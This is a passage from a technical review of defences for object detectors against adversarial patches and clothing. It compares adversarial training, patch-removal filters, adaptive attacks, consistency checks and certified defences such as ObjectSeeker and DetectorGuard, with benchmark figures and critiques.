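These figures are AP, so 60.2 doesn't mean the detector found 60.2% of the people. As with Pattern A in the first section, AP can stay high even when everyone's confidence score drops below the threshold. The results would be easier to apply to a real camera if they included the share of people detected at a fixed threshold.

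### Patches alone were not enough

Li, Zhu and colleagues also trained the detector with parts of the method left out:

| Training images | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Chosen parts of patches and faint noise | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on patches alone gave no protection at all. Its AP of 35.4 against AdvPatch is slightly below the undefended detector's 37.3. Faint noise made most of the difference against patches, while choosing the most sensitive squares mattered most against the outfits. (Two of the paper's smaller tables print 63.3 instead of 60.2 for the full method, but the main table and two others have 60.2.)

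Bigger training patches didn't work as a substitute for the noise. In a version with 16 small squares per patch, doubling the patch's width lowered AP from 78.3 to 63.4 against AdvPatch and from 50.8 to 24.6 against AdvTexture. Li, Zhu and colleagues suspect that a large, strong patch leaves the detector too little of the object to learn from. Faint noise covers the whole object but leaves it recognisable.

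The result against AdvTexture also depends on other details. AP was 14.2 when the program chose the small squares at random and 19.0 when it kept 70% of them instead of half. The researchers compared these settings on the same attacks as in their main table. If they also used those attacks to pick the settings, the 60.2 is probably a little high, and a new texture might reduce AP further.

The gains also varied between detectors. On FCOS, a one-stage detector, AP against AdvPatch rose only from 53.9 to 58.0, but against AdvTexture it rose from 0.0 to 55.1. On DN-DETR, AP rose from 2.4 to 56.3 against AdvPatch but only from 0.3 to 16.8 against AdvTexture. In a separate test with a small patch on every object in the COCO photographs, PBCAT beat whole-image training by about 7 points on Faster R-CNN and by only about 1 point on the other two detectors.

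There are no results for YOLO, because its versions use their own backbones and nobody had published adversarially trained ones for the researchers to start from. This is a significant gap, since many of the real patterns described earlier target YOLO.

Li, Zhu and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printing usually weakens a pattern. This is true on average, but in Yuan and Zhang's comparison the printed patch worked better than the digitally pasted one in some views. Li, Zhu and colleagues also ran the trained Faster R-CNN on four videos of people wearing the two kinds of outfit, and it detected the people in most frames. The makers of the outfits had supplied the videos, so this tested existing clothes, not clothes designed to beat the new detector.

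### Known patches and new ones

PBCAT keeps recomputing its patches as the detector changes. Generating a varied set in advance and training on that takes less computation. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) tried this with YOLOv5 in *IPG*.

Computing one patch in the usual way took 49.4 hours, and patches made that way tend to be similar. The researchers instead updated a patch on a series of small random batches of photographs, saving the result after each batch. This produced 25 patches in 112.6 hours, or 11.1 times as many per hour. These patches were slightly weaker, with an average success rate of 60.0% at hiding objects, compared with 66.9% for the usual method.

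Lee and colleagues then retrained the detector on a mixture of clean photographs and photographs with 50 of these patches. Clean AP fell only slightly, from 65.8 to 65.5. The success rate of the patches used in training fell from 62.1% to 16.2%, but new patches computed against the retrained detector succeeded 58.8% of the time. This drop of about 3 points is little defence against an attacker who can make new patches, although Lee and colleagues describe the improvement as significant.

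The results on known patches are also odd. Averaged over stricter IoU thresholds, the retrained detector's AP was 75.5 on photographs with those patches and 46.8 on clean ones, though a harmful patch shouldn't make objects easier to find. The detector may have learned to use the patches as clues to the objects' positions, or the test may have included photographs from the training set.

The contrast with PBCAT suggests that the inner search has to continue during training, although the two studies differ in many other ways. Training also helps less when it uses the wrong class of object or type of patch, as *AdROD* (2026) found for traffic signs.

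### Training with a few hundred photographs

Adversarial training needs a lot of data, which many users don't have. *ARMOR* describes a detector meant to find cars in images from a camera looking down on a street, even when the cars have an adversarial patch on the roof. With only 780 labelled training images, ordinary adversarial training was unstable and gave bad results.

Their alternative doesn't compute any attacks. They put patches of random pixels on the cars and, for part of the training, painted everything outside the cars' boxes black. A final phase mixed these images with ones that had their normal backgrounds. They measured the average confidence score on the real cars:

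| Training | No patch | Patch computed on the original detector | Patch computed against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Street images with varied weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Random patches added | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Black backgrounds added | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Final mixed phase added | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Training on black backgrounds gave most of the protection against the strongest patch. This fits Saha and colleagues' finding that detectors rely on an object's surroundings, which an attacker can exploit. But training only on black backgrounds made the detector report ordinary parts of the street as cars, and clean AP fell to 64. The mixed phase brought it back to 100.

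The second row is a real case of Pattern A. With the patch computed against that detector, AP was still 95, but the average confidence was 0.14, so a threshold of 0.5 would discard most of the cars.

When the researchers varied the attack, the most effective version lowered the full method's average confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. With printed patches on real car roofs, its confidence was 0.75, compared with 0.38 for the detector in the second row, but the researchers had computed those patches on the original detector. The method did less well with motion blur, which they filmed using palm-sized toy cars. Without a patch, its confidence in that test was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the detector in the second row.

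The main test set contained only 63 images from the same street. A second set, from a drone above a car park, gave similar results, with 0.71 under the strongest attack compared with 0.43 for ordinary retraining. Both tests used cars seen from above, so the patch always faced the camera. It's unclear whether random patches and black backgrounds would help as much with people in patterned clothes.

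### Limiting how fast the output can change

Lébé and colleagues resist attacks through the design of the network. If a small change to the image can't change the output much, an attacker has little to work with. The condition is

change in output ≤ L × change in image

where both changes are overall distances, the square root of the sum of all the squared differences. The number L is called the Lipschitz constant. In a chain of layers, L is at most the product of the layers' own constants. Ten layers that can each stretch a change by a factor of 1.5 could together stretch it by a factor of 58. LipSSD, a modified SSD, therefore holds nearly every layer to 1. The limit applies to the path that produces the class scores, while the last layers that place the boxes remain free.

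Lébé and colleagues used the same 4,952 photographs as Li, Chen and Hu, and allowed attacks to change each one by a total distance of 3. Six attacks each reduced the ordinary SSD's AP to 2.6 or less. LipSSD kept an AP between 16.6 and 52.0, although it was not trained on adversarial examples. But on clean images its AP was 56.6, compared with 78.7 for the ordinary SSD. A version of LipSSD with looser limits reached 65.1 on clean images and between 7.0 and 40.0 under attack.

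LipSSD lost much less clean accuracy on pictures of roads and runways. On road scenes, its clean AP was 76.8, compared with 79.8 for the ordinary detector. Under a hiding attack, LipSSD scored 75.9 and the ordinary detector 32.7. These attacks were very mild, though. They changed images of 1024 by 1024 pixels by a distance of 1, which is about a seventh of a brightness step per color value if spread evenly.

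Lébé and colleagues also combined the looser version with Zhang and Wang's training. Compared with an SSD that had the same training but no limits, the combined detector did slightly worse against the two attacks used in training and better against the other four. The biggest gain was against misnaming, where AP rose from 38.4 to 53.7. Limiting L therefore seems to help most with attacks the detector wasn't trained on. It roughly doubles training time but doesn't slow the finished detector.

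The tests covered only faint noise, and it would be hard to get the same protection against patches. In the earlier example, the shirt covered 5% of the image, and each of the shirt's 25,958 values could change by 0.5. That is a distance of about 81, or 27 times the limit of 3. The same bound would then allow the output to change 27 times as much.

### What resistance costs

Adversarially trained detectors usually do worse on clean photographs. In Li, Chen and Hu's tests on COCO, Faster R-CNN's clean AP was 62.2 with ordinary training and 49.3 with their best method for the same backbone. Under attack, the adversarially trained detector's AP fell to 25.5, about half its clean score.

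PBCAT's much smaller loss of 0.8 points was measured on photographs in which people are easy to find. Its training recipe is nearly the same as Li, Chen and Hu's, so its effect on clean accuracy across all 80 COCO classes may be much closer to theirs.

One possible reason for the loss is that a detector that learns to ignore the fragile features Ilyas and colleagues describe also gives up useful evidence. This would explain the conflict that Dong and colleagues measured between clean and attacked images.

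However, some of the loss comes from the way people train the detectors. When Lébé and colleagues repeated Zhang and Wang's training on SSD, clean AP was 46.6 with the original set-up. After they changed the set-up and removed batch normalisation, a standard component, clean AP rose to 64.1 and the detector became more robust. The newer backbone in Li, Chen and Hu's tests also raised Faster R-CNN's AP, to 55.4 on clean photographs and 32.4 under attack. Researchers can therefore still improve clean accuracy and robustness together, even if some trade-off remains.

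Accuracy drops most for small objects. On these, Faster R-CNN's clean AP, averaged over stricter IoU thresholds, was 24.3 with ordinary training and 15.0 with Li, Chen and Hu's method. Under attack, the detector trained with their method had an AP of 5.6. A distant pedestrian is a small object in the image, so a driverless car using this detector would be more likely to miss one even when nobody is attacking it.

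## Can suspicious patterns be found and removed?

A filter searches each image for anything that looks like an adversarial patch, covers it, and passes the rest of the image to the detector. Someone who already has a working detector can put a filter in front of it without changing the detector. Adversarial training does change the detector, and usually makes it less accurate on clean photographs.

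It is hard to tell an adversarial patch from a poster, a hedge or a brightly patterned shirt. Filters differ mainly in the clue they use to tell them apart.

### What gives a patch away

Many early patches look like coloured noise, with sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. LGS (2019), short for local gradients smoothing, measures these changes and smooths the areas where they are strongest. ("Gradient" here means these changes, not the sensitivity of a score.) Jedi (2023) measures how much information each part of the image contains. A clear sky contains little, because a few shades of blue describe it almost completely, while a computed patch contains a lot. Leaves and brickwork also contain a lot, and Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, blame such busy areas for Jedi's uneven results. Zmask (2023) looks for unusually strong features inside the network, much as Yu and colleagues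 did.

Other filters learn from examples. *Segment and Complete* (2021) introduced SAC, a network that marks the pixels belonging to a patch. NAPGuard (2024) is an object detector that draws boxes around patches. AD-YOLO (2021) adds "patch" to the classes a YOLO detector can report. All three depend on what the patches in their training images looked like.

NutNet and DIFFender (both 2024) use generative models, networks that produce images. According to Zheng and colleagues, NutNet learns to rebuild only ordinary images, so it rebuilds a patch badly. It then covers the places where the copy doesn't match the original. DIFFender uses a text-guided image generator to find the patch and paint in a plausible replacement.

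PAD, the filter by Jing and colleagues, needs no training on patches. It looks for regions that don't fit the rest of the scene.

### One photograph, step by step

Suppose a 416-by-416-pixel photograph shows a man in a park with an 80-by-80-pixel patch on his coat, and the detector misses him. PAD first slides a small window over the image and measures how much information each window shares with its four neighbours. Neighbouring windows of grass share a lot, while a patch shares little with the coat around it. PAD then compresses the image again and measures how much each pixel changes. The patch and the photograph come from different sources and often differ in quality, so compression affects them differently.

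PAD averages the two resulting maps and discards the lowest 80% of the values. That leaves about 34,600 pixels, most of which must lie outside the patch, since the patch has only 6,400. PAD removes the scattered specks, then runs SAM, a general-purpose model that outlines every region in an image. It selects any region with more than half its area covered by the remaining pixels. Ideally, the only such region is the patch. PAD paints it black and the detector runs on the new image. The man now has a black square on his coat, but his head and legs are visible and the detector finds him.

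A patch should share little information with its neighbours, but PAD's published formula gives high values to windows that share a lot, and the later steps keep those high values. The description may leave out a step that reverses these values. Otherwise, PAD may work for a different reason, for example because a busy patch has more information to share.

Other filters also find the patch, cover it and run the detector again. Some fill the patch with grey or an invented background instead of black, but Zheng and colleagues found that this made little difference.

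### Nine filters and 94,000 images

Most papers test a new filter on their own choice of patches, which makes their results hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences on the same images: nine filters, and two certified defences that came out behind the best filters. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to compute 94 patches, and pasted each one into 1,000 photographs. These are the results for patches meant to hide people:

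| Filter | AP, clean | Mean AP, patches | Worst AP, patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | – |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| AD-YOLO | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 |

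NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard perform almost equally well on average, but NutNet has the best worst case. It is also much faster, taking 71 milliseconds per image compared with 459 for NAPGuard and about 30 seconds for PAD. At 20 frames per second, PAD would need about ten minutes to process one second of video. SAC was the fastest at 44 milliseconds, and DIFFender took about 12 seconds.

A filter can also make detection worse. With YOLOv7, the detector that withstood the patches best, NutNet lowered AP from 65.1 to 63.7 on patched images and by 8 points on clean ones.

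The rise from 31 to 77 probably overstates how well NutNet works. Zheng and colleagues also give separate results for five of the attacks. Without a filter, AP was 34, 37 and 44 for three ordinary patches and 71 and 73 for two that look like dogs, an average of 52. With NutNet, the average for the same five was 76.5, as in the main table, a gain of about 25 points. The unfiltered figure of 30.74 therefore seems to come from a harsher set of attacks than the filters' averages do.

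Zheng and colleagues also tried a patch that makes detectors report a person who isn't there. PAD and NutNet removed all the false people on all six detectors tested. AD-YOLO made the problem slightly worse on five of the six because it classified the patch as a person.

### A good mask is not enough

NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other filter. Against AdvPatch, the square pattern by Thys and colleagues, its masks overlapped the real patches by 65% (IoU), compared with 21% for NutNet. Yet AP was almost the same, at 74.4 with NAPGuard and 72.3 with NutNet. Against another pattern, NAPGuard's masks again fit better, but AP was lower, at 68.2 compared with 80.2 for NutNet.

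Overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), is a poor guide to whether a mask hides a patch, because it penalises mistakes that may not matter. A mask that covers the whole patch and four times as much background has an IoU of only 0.2, even though it hides the entire pattern. A mask that covers 60% of the patch and no background has an IoU of 0.6 but leaves 40% of the pattern in view.

Covering too much can make detection worse when the extra area includes part of the person. Larger patches were easier for the filters to find, but AP was lower, probably in part because a larger black area leaves less of the person to detect.

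### Filters on printed patches

Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 of their patches and took 540 pictures of them with a phone, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres. The filters did worst when the patch was within 30° of facing the camera, with average precision (AP) 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. They did better in brighter light. PAD did worse than many of the other filters because it often misidentified people as patches and covered them up.

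Jing and colleagues had reported much better results for PAD. On the photographed patches of *APRICOT*, which are designed to make a detector report false objects, PAD cut the patches' success rate to 2.27%. But that measure counts only the false objects, so it doesn't penalize a filter for blacking out a real person. PAD also beat SAC and Jedi on 1,100 of Jing and colleagues' own photographs of people holding patches, which is harder to reconcile with the later result.

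A filter can also work well against one pattern and fail against another. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested filters on videos of people in two printed adversarial outfits. With LGS, AP was 0.4 for the first outfit and 98.8 for the second. With SAC, it was 60.8 for the first and 5.9 for the second. An adversarially trained detector with no filter scored 99 and 100. This test did not include adaptive attacks against the filters or the trained detector.

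### Patches that look like dogs

To make a naturalistic patch, an attacker restricts the search to pictures that an image generator can produce, such as dogs. The patch then looks like an ordinary print on a shirt. Zheng and colleagues tested two of these:

| Patch | No filter | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 68.4 | 72.3 |
| Dog, older generator | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 80.5 |
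| Dog, newer generator | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 84.6 | 81.3 |

The filters barely helped against the dog patches, and SAC didn't help at all. But the dog patches did much less damage, so there was less to repair. With NutNet, AP was higher against the dog patches than against AdvPatch. A fairer comparison is the share of the lost AP that a filter restores. AdvPatch lowered AP by about 59 points, and NutNet restored 38 of them, or 65%. The older dog patch lowered it by about 19 points, and NutNet restored 7, or 37%. The filters are therefore less effective against naturalistic patches, but the difference is smaller than the raw gains suggest.

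In Jing and colleagues' tests on YOLOv5s, six naturalistic patches lowered AP to between 30 and 38, about as far as ordinary printed patches did. On Faster R-CNN, SAC located fewer than 2% of the patches for five of the six designs, while PAD located between 31% and 81%, depending on the design.

Zheng and colleagues think filters miss the dog patches because they are unlike the patches used to develop the filters. They compared designs with a standard score that uses a trained network to measure how different two sets of images are. Among patches computed on Faster R-CNN, the ordinary designs scored 57 to 75 against one another, while the dogs scored 149 to 173 against the ordinary designs. Earlier researchers thought filters miss such patches because their fine detail resembles that of the surroundings, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between the dogs and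 the ordinary patches.

This explains the failures of trained patch finders well. One pattern that looks nothing like a dog scored far from all the others and also got past NAPGuard and AD-YOLO. Zheng and colleagues list it as an exception because it isn't naturalistic, but it supports their view that unfamiliarity is what matters. *AdROD*, a 2026 paper on driving, reports a similar case. The SAC filter cut the success rate of square patches on people from 59% of images to 12%, but it cut the rate for rectangular patches only from 69% to 64%.

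The explanation works less well for NutNet, which covered one of the dogs better than it covered AdvPatch and the other worse. NutNet looks for departures from ordinary images, and by the same score the dogs were further from clean photographs than the ordinary patches were, so it should have found the dogs more easily.

If unfamiliarity is the problem, more varied training images should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, AD-YOLO and NAPGuard on part of their collection, and AP rose by 15 points on average. Most of the patches in the tests were of types that also appeared in the training images, but two designs were new. On one of the new designs, SAC's AP rose from 4 to 71, NAPGuard's from 52 to 73, and AD-YOLO's only from 18 to 22.

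### Attackers who know about the filter

In the tests so far, the attackers computed their patches using only the detector, without accounting for the filter. But researchers usually publish how their filters work, so a realistic test needs an adaptive attack, in which the pattern is designed to fool the detector and get past the filter.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) describes defensive distillation, a training method for image classifiers that cut the success rate of an attack from 95% to under 0.5%. It shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰, which left the attacker's search with almost nothing to follow. But the weak spots remained, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner fooled such networks every time with a better search.

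In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences. Seven relied on making gradients hard to compute or use. New attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more, even though the developers had tried to test their defences against attacks tailored to them.

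The same is true of filters for detectors. The first column below gives Zheng and colleagues' averages for Faster R-CNN, with patches computed on the detector alone. The second gives Zhang and colleagues' results for the same type of detector under an adaptive version of AdvPatch.

| Filter | AP, attacker ignores the filter | AP, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.0 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.8 |
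| SAC | 65.8 | 57.7 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 |

The columns come from different studies and aren't strictly comparable, but the best filter in the first column lost most of its advantage in the second. The detector did worse with LGS than with no filter. None of the four filters protected much against whole-outfit textures, as PBCAT's comparison also found.

SAC and Jedi seem to hold up, but Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks and found SAC easy to defeat. Surviving an adaptive test shows only that one particular attack failed, so when two tests disagree, the lower result is the better guide. Both studies found Jedi fairly resistant, but its average was low to begin with. Zheng and colleagues suggest a good reason for the resistance, which is that a patch with less information is also weaker.

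### Is PAD's resistance real?

Zheng and colleagues' adaptive attack had little effect on PAD. Some of this resistance may be real, because an attacker has fewer ways to fool the detector with a pattern that must match its surroundings in both content and image quality.

However, Zheng and colleagues couldn't compute gradients through SAM, the model that PAD uses to outline regions, so they attacked PAD's two clues indirectly. Athalye and colleagues warned that an attack in this situation may fail only because the calculation is difficult, and that a better search could still find effective patterns. The main text of Jing and colleagues' paper reports no adaptive test. PAD has therefore survived one indirect attack, which is weak evidence that it is robust. DIFFender's relative resistance raises the same doubt, since Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the randomness in its image generator,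 which makes the attacker's search harder.

### A filter in front of a trained detector

Zhang and colleagues filtered each image before passing it to an adversarially trained detector, Faster R-CNN. The filter splits the image into detail at several scales, from fine grain to broad blotches, and blurs the areas where the detail is unusually strong. It is meant to remove strong patterns, while the detector is meant to resist any that are faint enough to get through.

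| Protection | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 58.8 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial training alone | 55.5 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Both | 88.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

These are the lowest results from adaptive attacks. The combination did better on two of the three patterns than PBCAT, which scored 77.6, 60.2 and 56.4 in a very similar test. The combination runs the detector on four versions of each image and takes about 2.5 times as long. On YOLOv8, it averaged 57.8, compared with 53.1 for LGS in front of the same trained detector.

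Zhang and colleagues support the combination with a proof that a faint change contains little detail at any scale. But their argument requires the converse, that a change with little detail must be faint, and that doesn't follow. The case for the combination therefore depends on the tests.

### Two models that should agree

Some defences don't look for a patch at all. They check whether the detector's output makes sense. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares a detector with a segmentation model, which outlines each object instead of drawing a box around it. Two results match if they have the same label and overlap enough. The agreement score is

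2 × matches / (objects from the detector + objects from the segmentation model)

If the detector reports ten objects, the segmentation model reports eight, and six match, the score is 12/18, or 0.67. A low score raises an alarm.

The researchers attacked 1,000 driving photographs with faint changes to the whole image, up to 16/255 per value. For one pair of models, the average score was 0.91 on clean photographs, 0.10 after an attack on the detector and 0.06 after an attack on the segmentation model. An adaptive attack on both models raised the average to 0.52 and still ruined both outputs. Even then, the clean photograph had the higher score in about 95% of comparisons with an attacked one.

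These attacks are easy to notice because they disrupt the whole scene, but a shirt that hides one person is harder to notice. If both models would normally find the same ten objects and the detector misses one, the score is 18/19, or 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean photographs. Checking each object would suit patches better than scoring the whole image.

The only test with a printed object used a stop sign designed to fool only the detector. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model found it and the system logged an alert. An alert doesn't show which model is right, and in this test it had no effect on the driving.

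### Objects that vanish too suddenly

Real objects usually leave a video gradually, by shrinking into the distance or passing behind something. *AdROD* uses this to spot hiding attacks. If a tracked object disappears abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the system runs up to ten randomly altered versions of the detector and checks whether any finds the object. Each version has slightly different parameters and works on a differently scrambled copy of the image, so a pattern that fools the original is less likely to fool them all.

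The researchers put a printed patch on a stop sign and drove towards it from 20 metres away. The ordinary detector found the sign until about 12 metres, then missed it in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. With the defence, the attack succeeded in 5.8% of frames on average. A second mode, which runs the altered detectors all the time, reduced this to 2.5% but took about 13 times as long as the detector alone. The tracking version adds 3% to the detector's running time until something vanishes, and about five times the usual time once it is active.

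The results were weaker in a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, where the sign appeared smaller in the camera image. The two patches tested succeeded in 76% and 72% of frames without the defence, and in about 34% with the tracking version. Judging by the percentages, each patch was probably tested on only about 30 frames.

The defence only works if the system has already detected the object at least once. If a person comes round a corner already wearing an effective pattern, there is no lost track to trigger the check. In a driving simulator, the tracking version missed no stops at up to 35 kilometres per hour, but it occasionally missed one at 40, and more often when the system processed fewer frames per second. The defence also does nothing about patterns that make a detector report objects that aren't there.

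The researchers tested adaptive attacks only on the mode that always runs. The attacker knew everything except the random numbers drawn for each frame, and the success rate rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. However, when the attacker's search used ten altered detectors instead of two, the patch's success rate fell even against the original detector, from 63% to 23%. This may be because the search problem was harder, so a more thorough attack might do better.

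### Other sensors

A printed pattern works through colour, which some sensors don't measure. Lidar, for example, measures distance with laser pulses, so a pedestrian in an adversarial shirt should still appear as a solid object of about the right size. If lidar detects something in the road and the camera's detector doesn't, a car can slow down without determining which is right.

There is less evidence for this check than for the others. Lidar also has weaknesses, and *AdROD* cites attacks that add false points to a lidar scan. Other sensors cannot replace a camera for objects whose meaning depends on print or colour, such as traffic signs and traffic lights.

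## Can any defence be proved to work?

A certificate is a proof that no attack within set limits can stop the detector from finding a particular object in a particular image. The limits might allow, for example, a single square patch covering 1% of the image.

The filters and training methods described so far come with no such proof. They have withstood the attacks that researchers tried, but someone may find a better one, as happened with RobustDet and several of the filters. A certificate covers every attack within its limits, including attacks by people who know exactly how the defence works. An object without a certificate may still be safe from those attacks, because the proof may be too weak to cover it, so the share of certified objects is a minimum for the share that are safe.

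Certificates are harder to produce for detectors than for classifiers. Lébé and colleagues point out that the proof has to cover each box's position as well as its label, and the steps that discard weak boxes and remove duplicates.

### The median of 2,000 noisy copies

In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) presented what they believe was the first certified defence for detectors. Their program makes 2,000 copies of an image and adds different random noise to each. A separate network removes most of the noise, because the detector was never trained on noisy images, and the detector then runs on all the copies.

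The program then combines 2,000 lists of boxes, which may differ in length and order. It groups the boxes by label and rough position, so that the boxes around one dog usually end up in the same slot. For each slot, it takes the median of the left edges, then does the same for the other three edges and the label.

Suppose the detector puts the left edge of a person's box at 100, 101, 102, 103 and 600 pixels in five copies. The average is about 201, which is far from the person, but the median is 102. The median is also always close to an answer the detector gave, whereas an average would put the box between two dogs if the detector boxed one dog in half the copies and the other dog in the rest.

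To state the guarantee, let Q_p(x) be the value that a share p of the noisy copies of image x fall below, so that the median is Q₀.₅(x). For every perturbation δ with a total distance below ε,

Q_a(x) ≤ Q₀.₅(x + δ) ≤ Q_b(x), where a = Φ(−ε/σ) and b = Φ(ε/σ)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, which gives a = 7.5% and b = 92.5%. If the middle 85% of the copies put the left edge between 98 and 107 pixels, no attack within the limit can move the median out of that range. (The program uses a slightly wider range to allow for luck in the sampling, so each bound holds with 99.999% confidence rather than certainty.)

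*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that the guarantee works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. On the original image, 92.5% of the copies put the edge below 107. An attack shifts all the copies a little, but the overlap is so large that this share can't drop below 50%, so the new median can't be above 107.

An average would give a much weaker guarantee, because the guarantee would have to cover the most extreme answers possible. In an image 640 pixels wide with an average edge at 320, the corresponding formula guarantees only that the average under attack will lie between 48 and 592, even if all 2,000 copies put the edge at exactly 320.

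Finally, the program tries all 16 combinations of the extreme edges. It certifies the box if the label can't change and the worst combination has an IoU above 0.5 with the true box.

The results on COCO were poor. Smoothing reduced YOLOv3's AP on clean photographs from 48.7 to 32.0, and its certified AP, the level that no attack within the limit can push it below, was 4.2. For Faster R-CNN, the certified AP was only 1.5. When Chiang and colleagues tested the smoothed YOLOv3 against the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues, recall fell by only 1.1%. They conclude that the detector is probably much more robust than the proof shows. That may be right, but the test may have been weak because their attack estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies.

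The limit of 0.36 is also tiny. Changing one colour value of one pixel from mid-grey to full brightness is a distance of 0.5, so this certificate can't cover any visible patch. It is also slow, since 2,000 runs take 44 seconds at the original YOLO's 45 images a second. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for smoothing nearly tenfold, but for classifiers, not detectors.

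### Bounds without noise

Certificates for faint changes can be calculated without random sampling. *VerifIoU* (2024) gives each pixel a range of possible values and calculates the resulting range for every later number in the network, including the edges of the box. It then uses the ranges for the edges to calculate the lowest possible IoU.

The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, which makes the method hard to use on large networks. Lébé and colleagues write that such methods can't yet handle large detectors and datasets. Their examples are detectors for single objects and a small runway detector that works on 128-by-128-pixel crops. Their own LipSSD limits how fast the output can change with the input, but has no certificate. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) is mainly about estimating a camera's position and angle relative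 to a known target. Its certified detector only checks whether that target is present in an uncluttered scene.

### Covering part of the picture

Covering an entire patch stops it from affecting the detector. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) builds a defence on this. The program draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it makes two copies of the image, each with a different side of the line blacked out. With 30 lines in each direction, that makes 120 copies. The program then runs an ordinary detector on the original and all the copies.

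For example, suppose a 400 by 400 pixel image is divided by three horizontal and three vertical lines, at 100, 200 and 300 pixels. A person's box is 100 pixels wide and runs from 50 to 350 pixels below the top edge. A 40 by 40 pixel patch, covering 1% of the image, is on their chest, between 130 and 170 pixels below the top edge. If the program blacks out everything above the horizontal line at 200, it removes the whole patch but leaves the lower half of the person visible. If the detector recognises a person from the hips and legs, it will do so whatever the patch looked like.

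The program still has to remove duplicates, and an attacker could try to exploit that step. It deletes a box found in a covered copy if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box of the same class from the original image. The attacker can influence the boxes in the original image, so they might try to make the detector report a useless box that causes the program to delete the good one. But the useless box would have to cover a minimum share of the person:

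(0.6 × area of the good box − the part of it outside the person's box) / area of the person's box

In the example, the good box has an area of 15,000 pixels and lies entirely inside the person's box, which has an area of 30,000. The result is 9,000/30,000, or 30%. So even if the attacker gets the good box deleted, the output still contains a box that covers at least 30% of the person.

To certify the person, the researchers repeat this check for every position where the attacker could put the patch. If the check fails at any position, the person isn't certified. The defence doesn't need the patch's size to run, but the researchers have to choose a size to calculate certificates.

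### An alarm instead of a box

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, offer a weaker guarantee. Their system will either find part of the object or raise an alarm.

One defence runs a second network beside the ordinary detector, without covering any of the image. This network checks for signs of any object, using features that each depend on only 33 by 33 pixels. On an image of 416 by 416 pixels, a patch 32 pixels wide can affect at most 64 of the network's 2,304 positions. The evidence for an object at each position can't go below zero, so the patch can at worst erase it at those 64. If enough evidence remains and the ordinary detector has drawn no box there, the system raises an alarm.

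An alarm is useful in a car that can hand control to a driver, but it doesn't locate the person. With YOLOv4 as the detector, the system raised a false alarm on 1.7% of clean road photographs. At 20 frames a second, that would average one every three seconds, although they would probably come in bursts because neighbouring frames are alike. The guarantee also doesn't stop an attacker from setting off alarms on purpose.

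Researchers have also developed alarms of this kind for classifiers. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), Zhou, Wei and colleagues certify an image if the system will flag every harmful patched version of it.

### How many objects have a certificate?

Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues compared ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard using the same detector, YOLOR, against one square patch covering 1% of the image. VOC is an older collection of photographs with 20 object classes.

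| Defence | Photographs | Patch far from the object | Patch near it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectSeeker | VOC | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| ObjectSeeker | COCO | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| DetectorGuard | VOC | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| DetectorGuard | COCO | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

These figures are shares of all labelled objects. The researchers set the confidence threshold so that the detector found 80% of the objects in clean VOC photographs and 60% in COCO. DetectorGuard's guarantee covers fewer objects and is also weaker, because an alarm can take the place of a box. ObjectSeeker can also guarantee the right class, but this lowers its figures by about three points. On clean VOC photographs, ObjectSeeker reduced AP only slightly, from 94.3 to 93.2.

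In ObjectSeeker's figures, an object counts as detected if a box covers any part of it. When the researchers required an IoU of 0.5, they could certify about 50% of VOC objects and 40% of COCO objects against patches far from the object.

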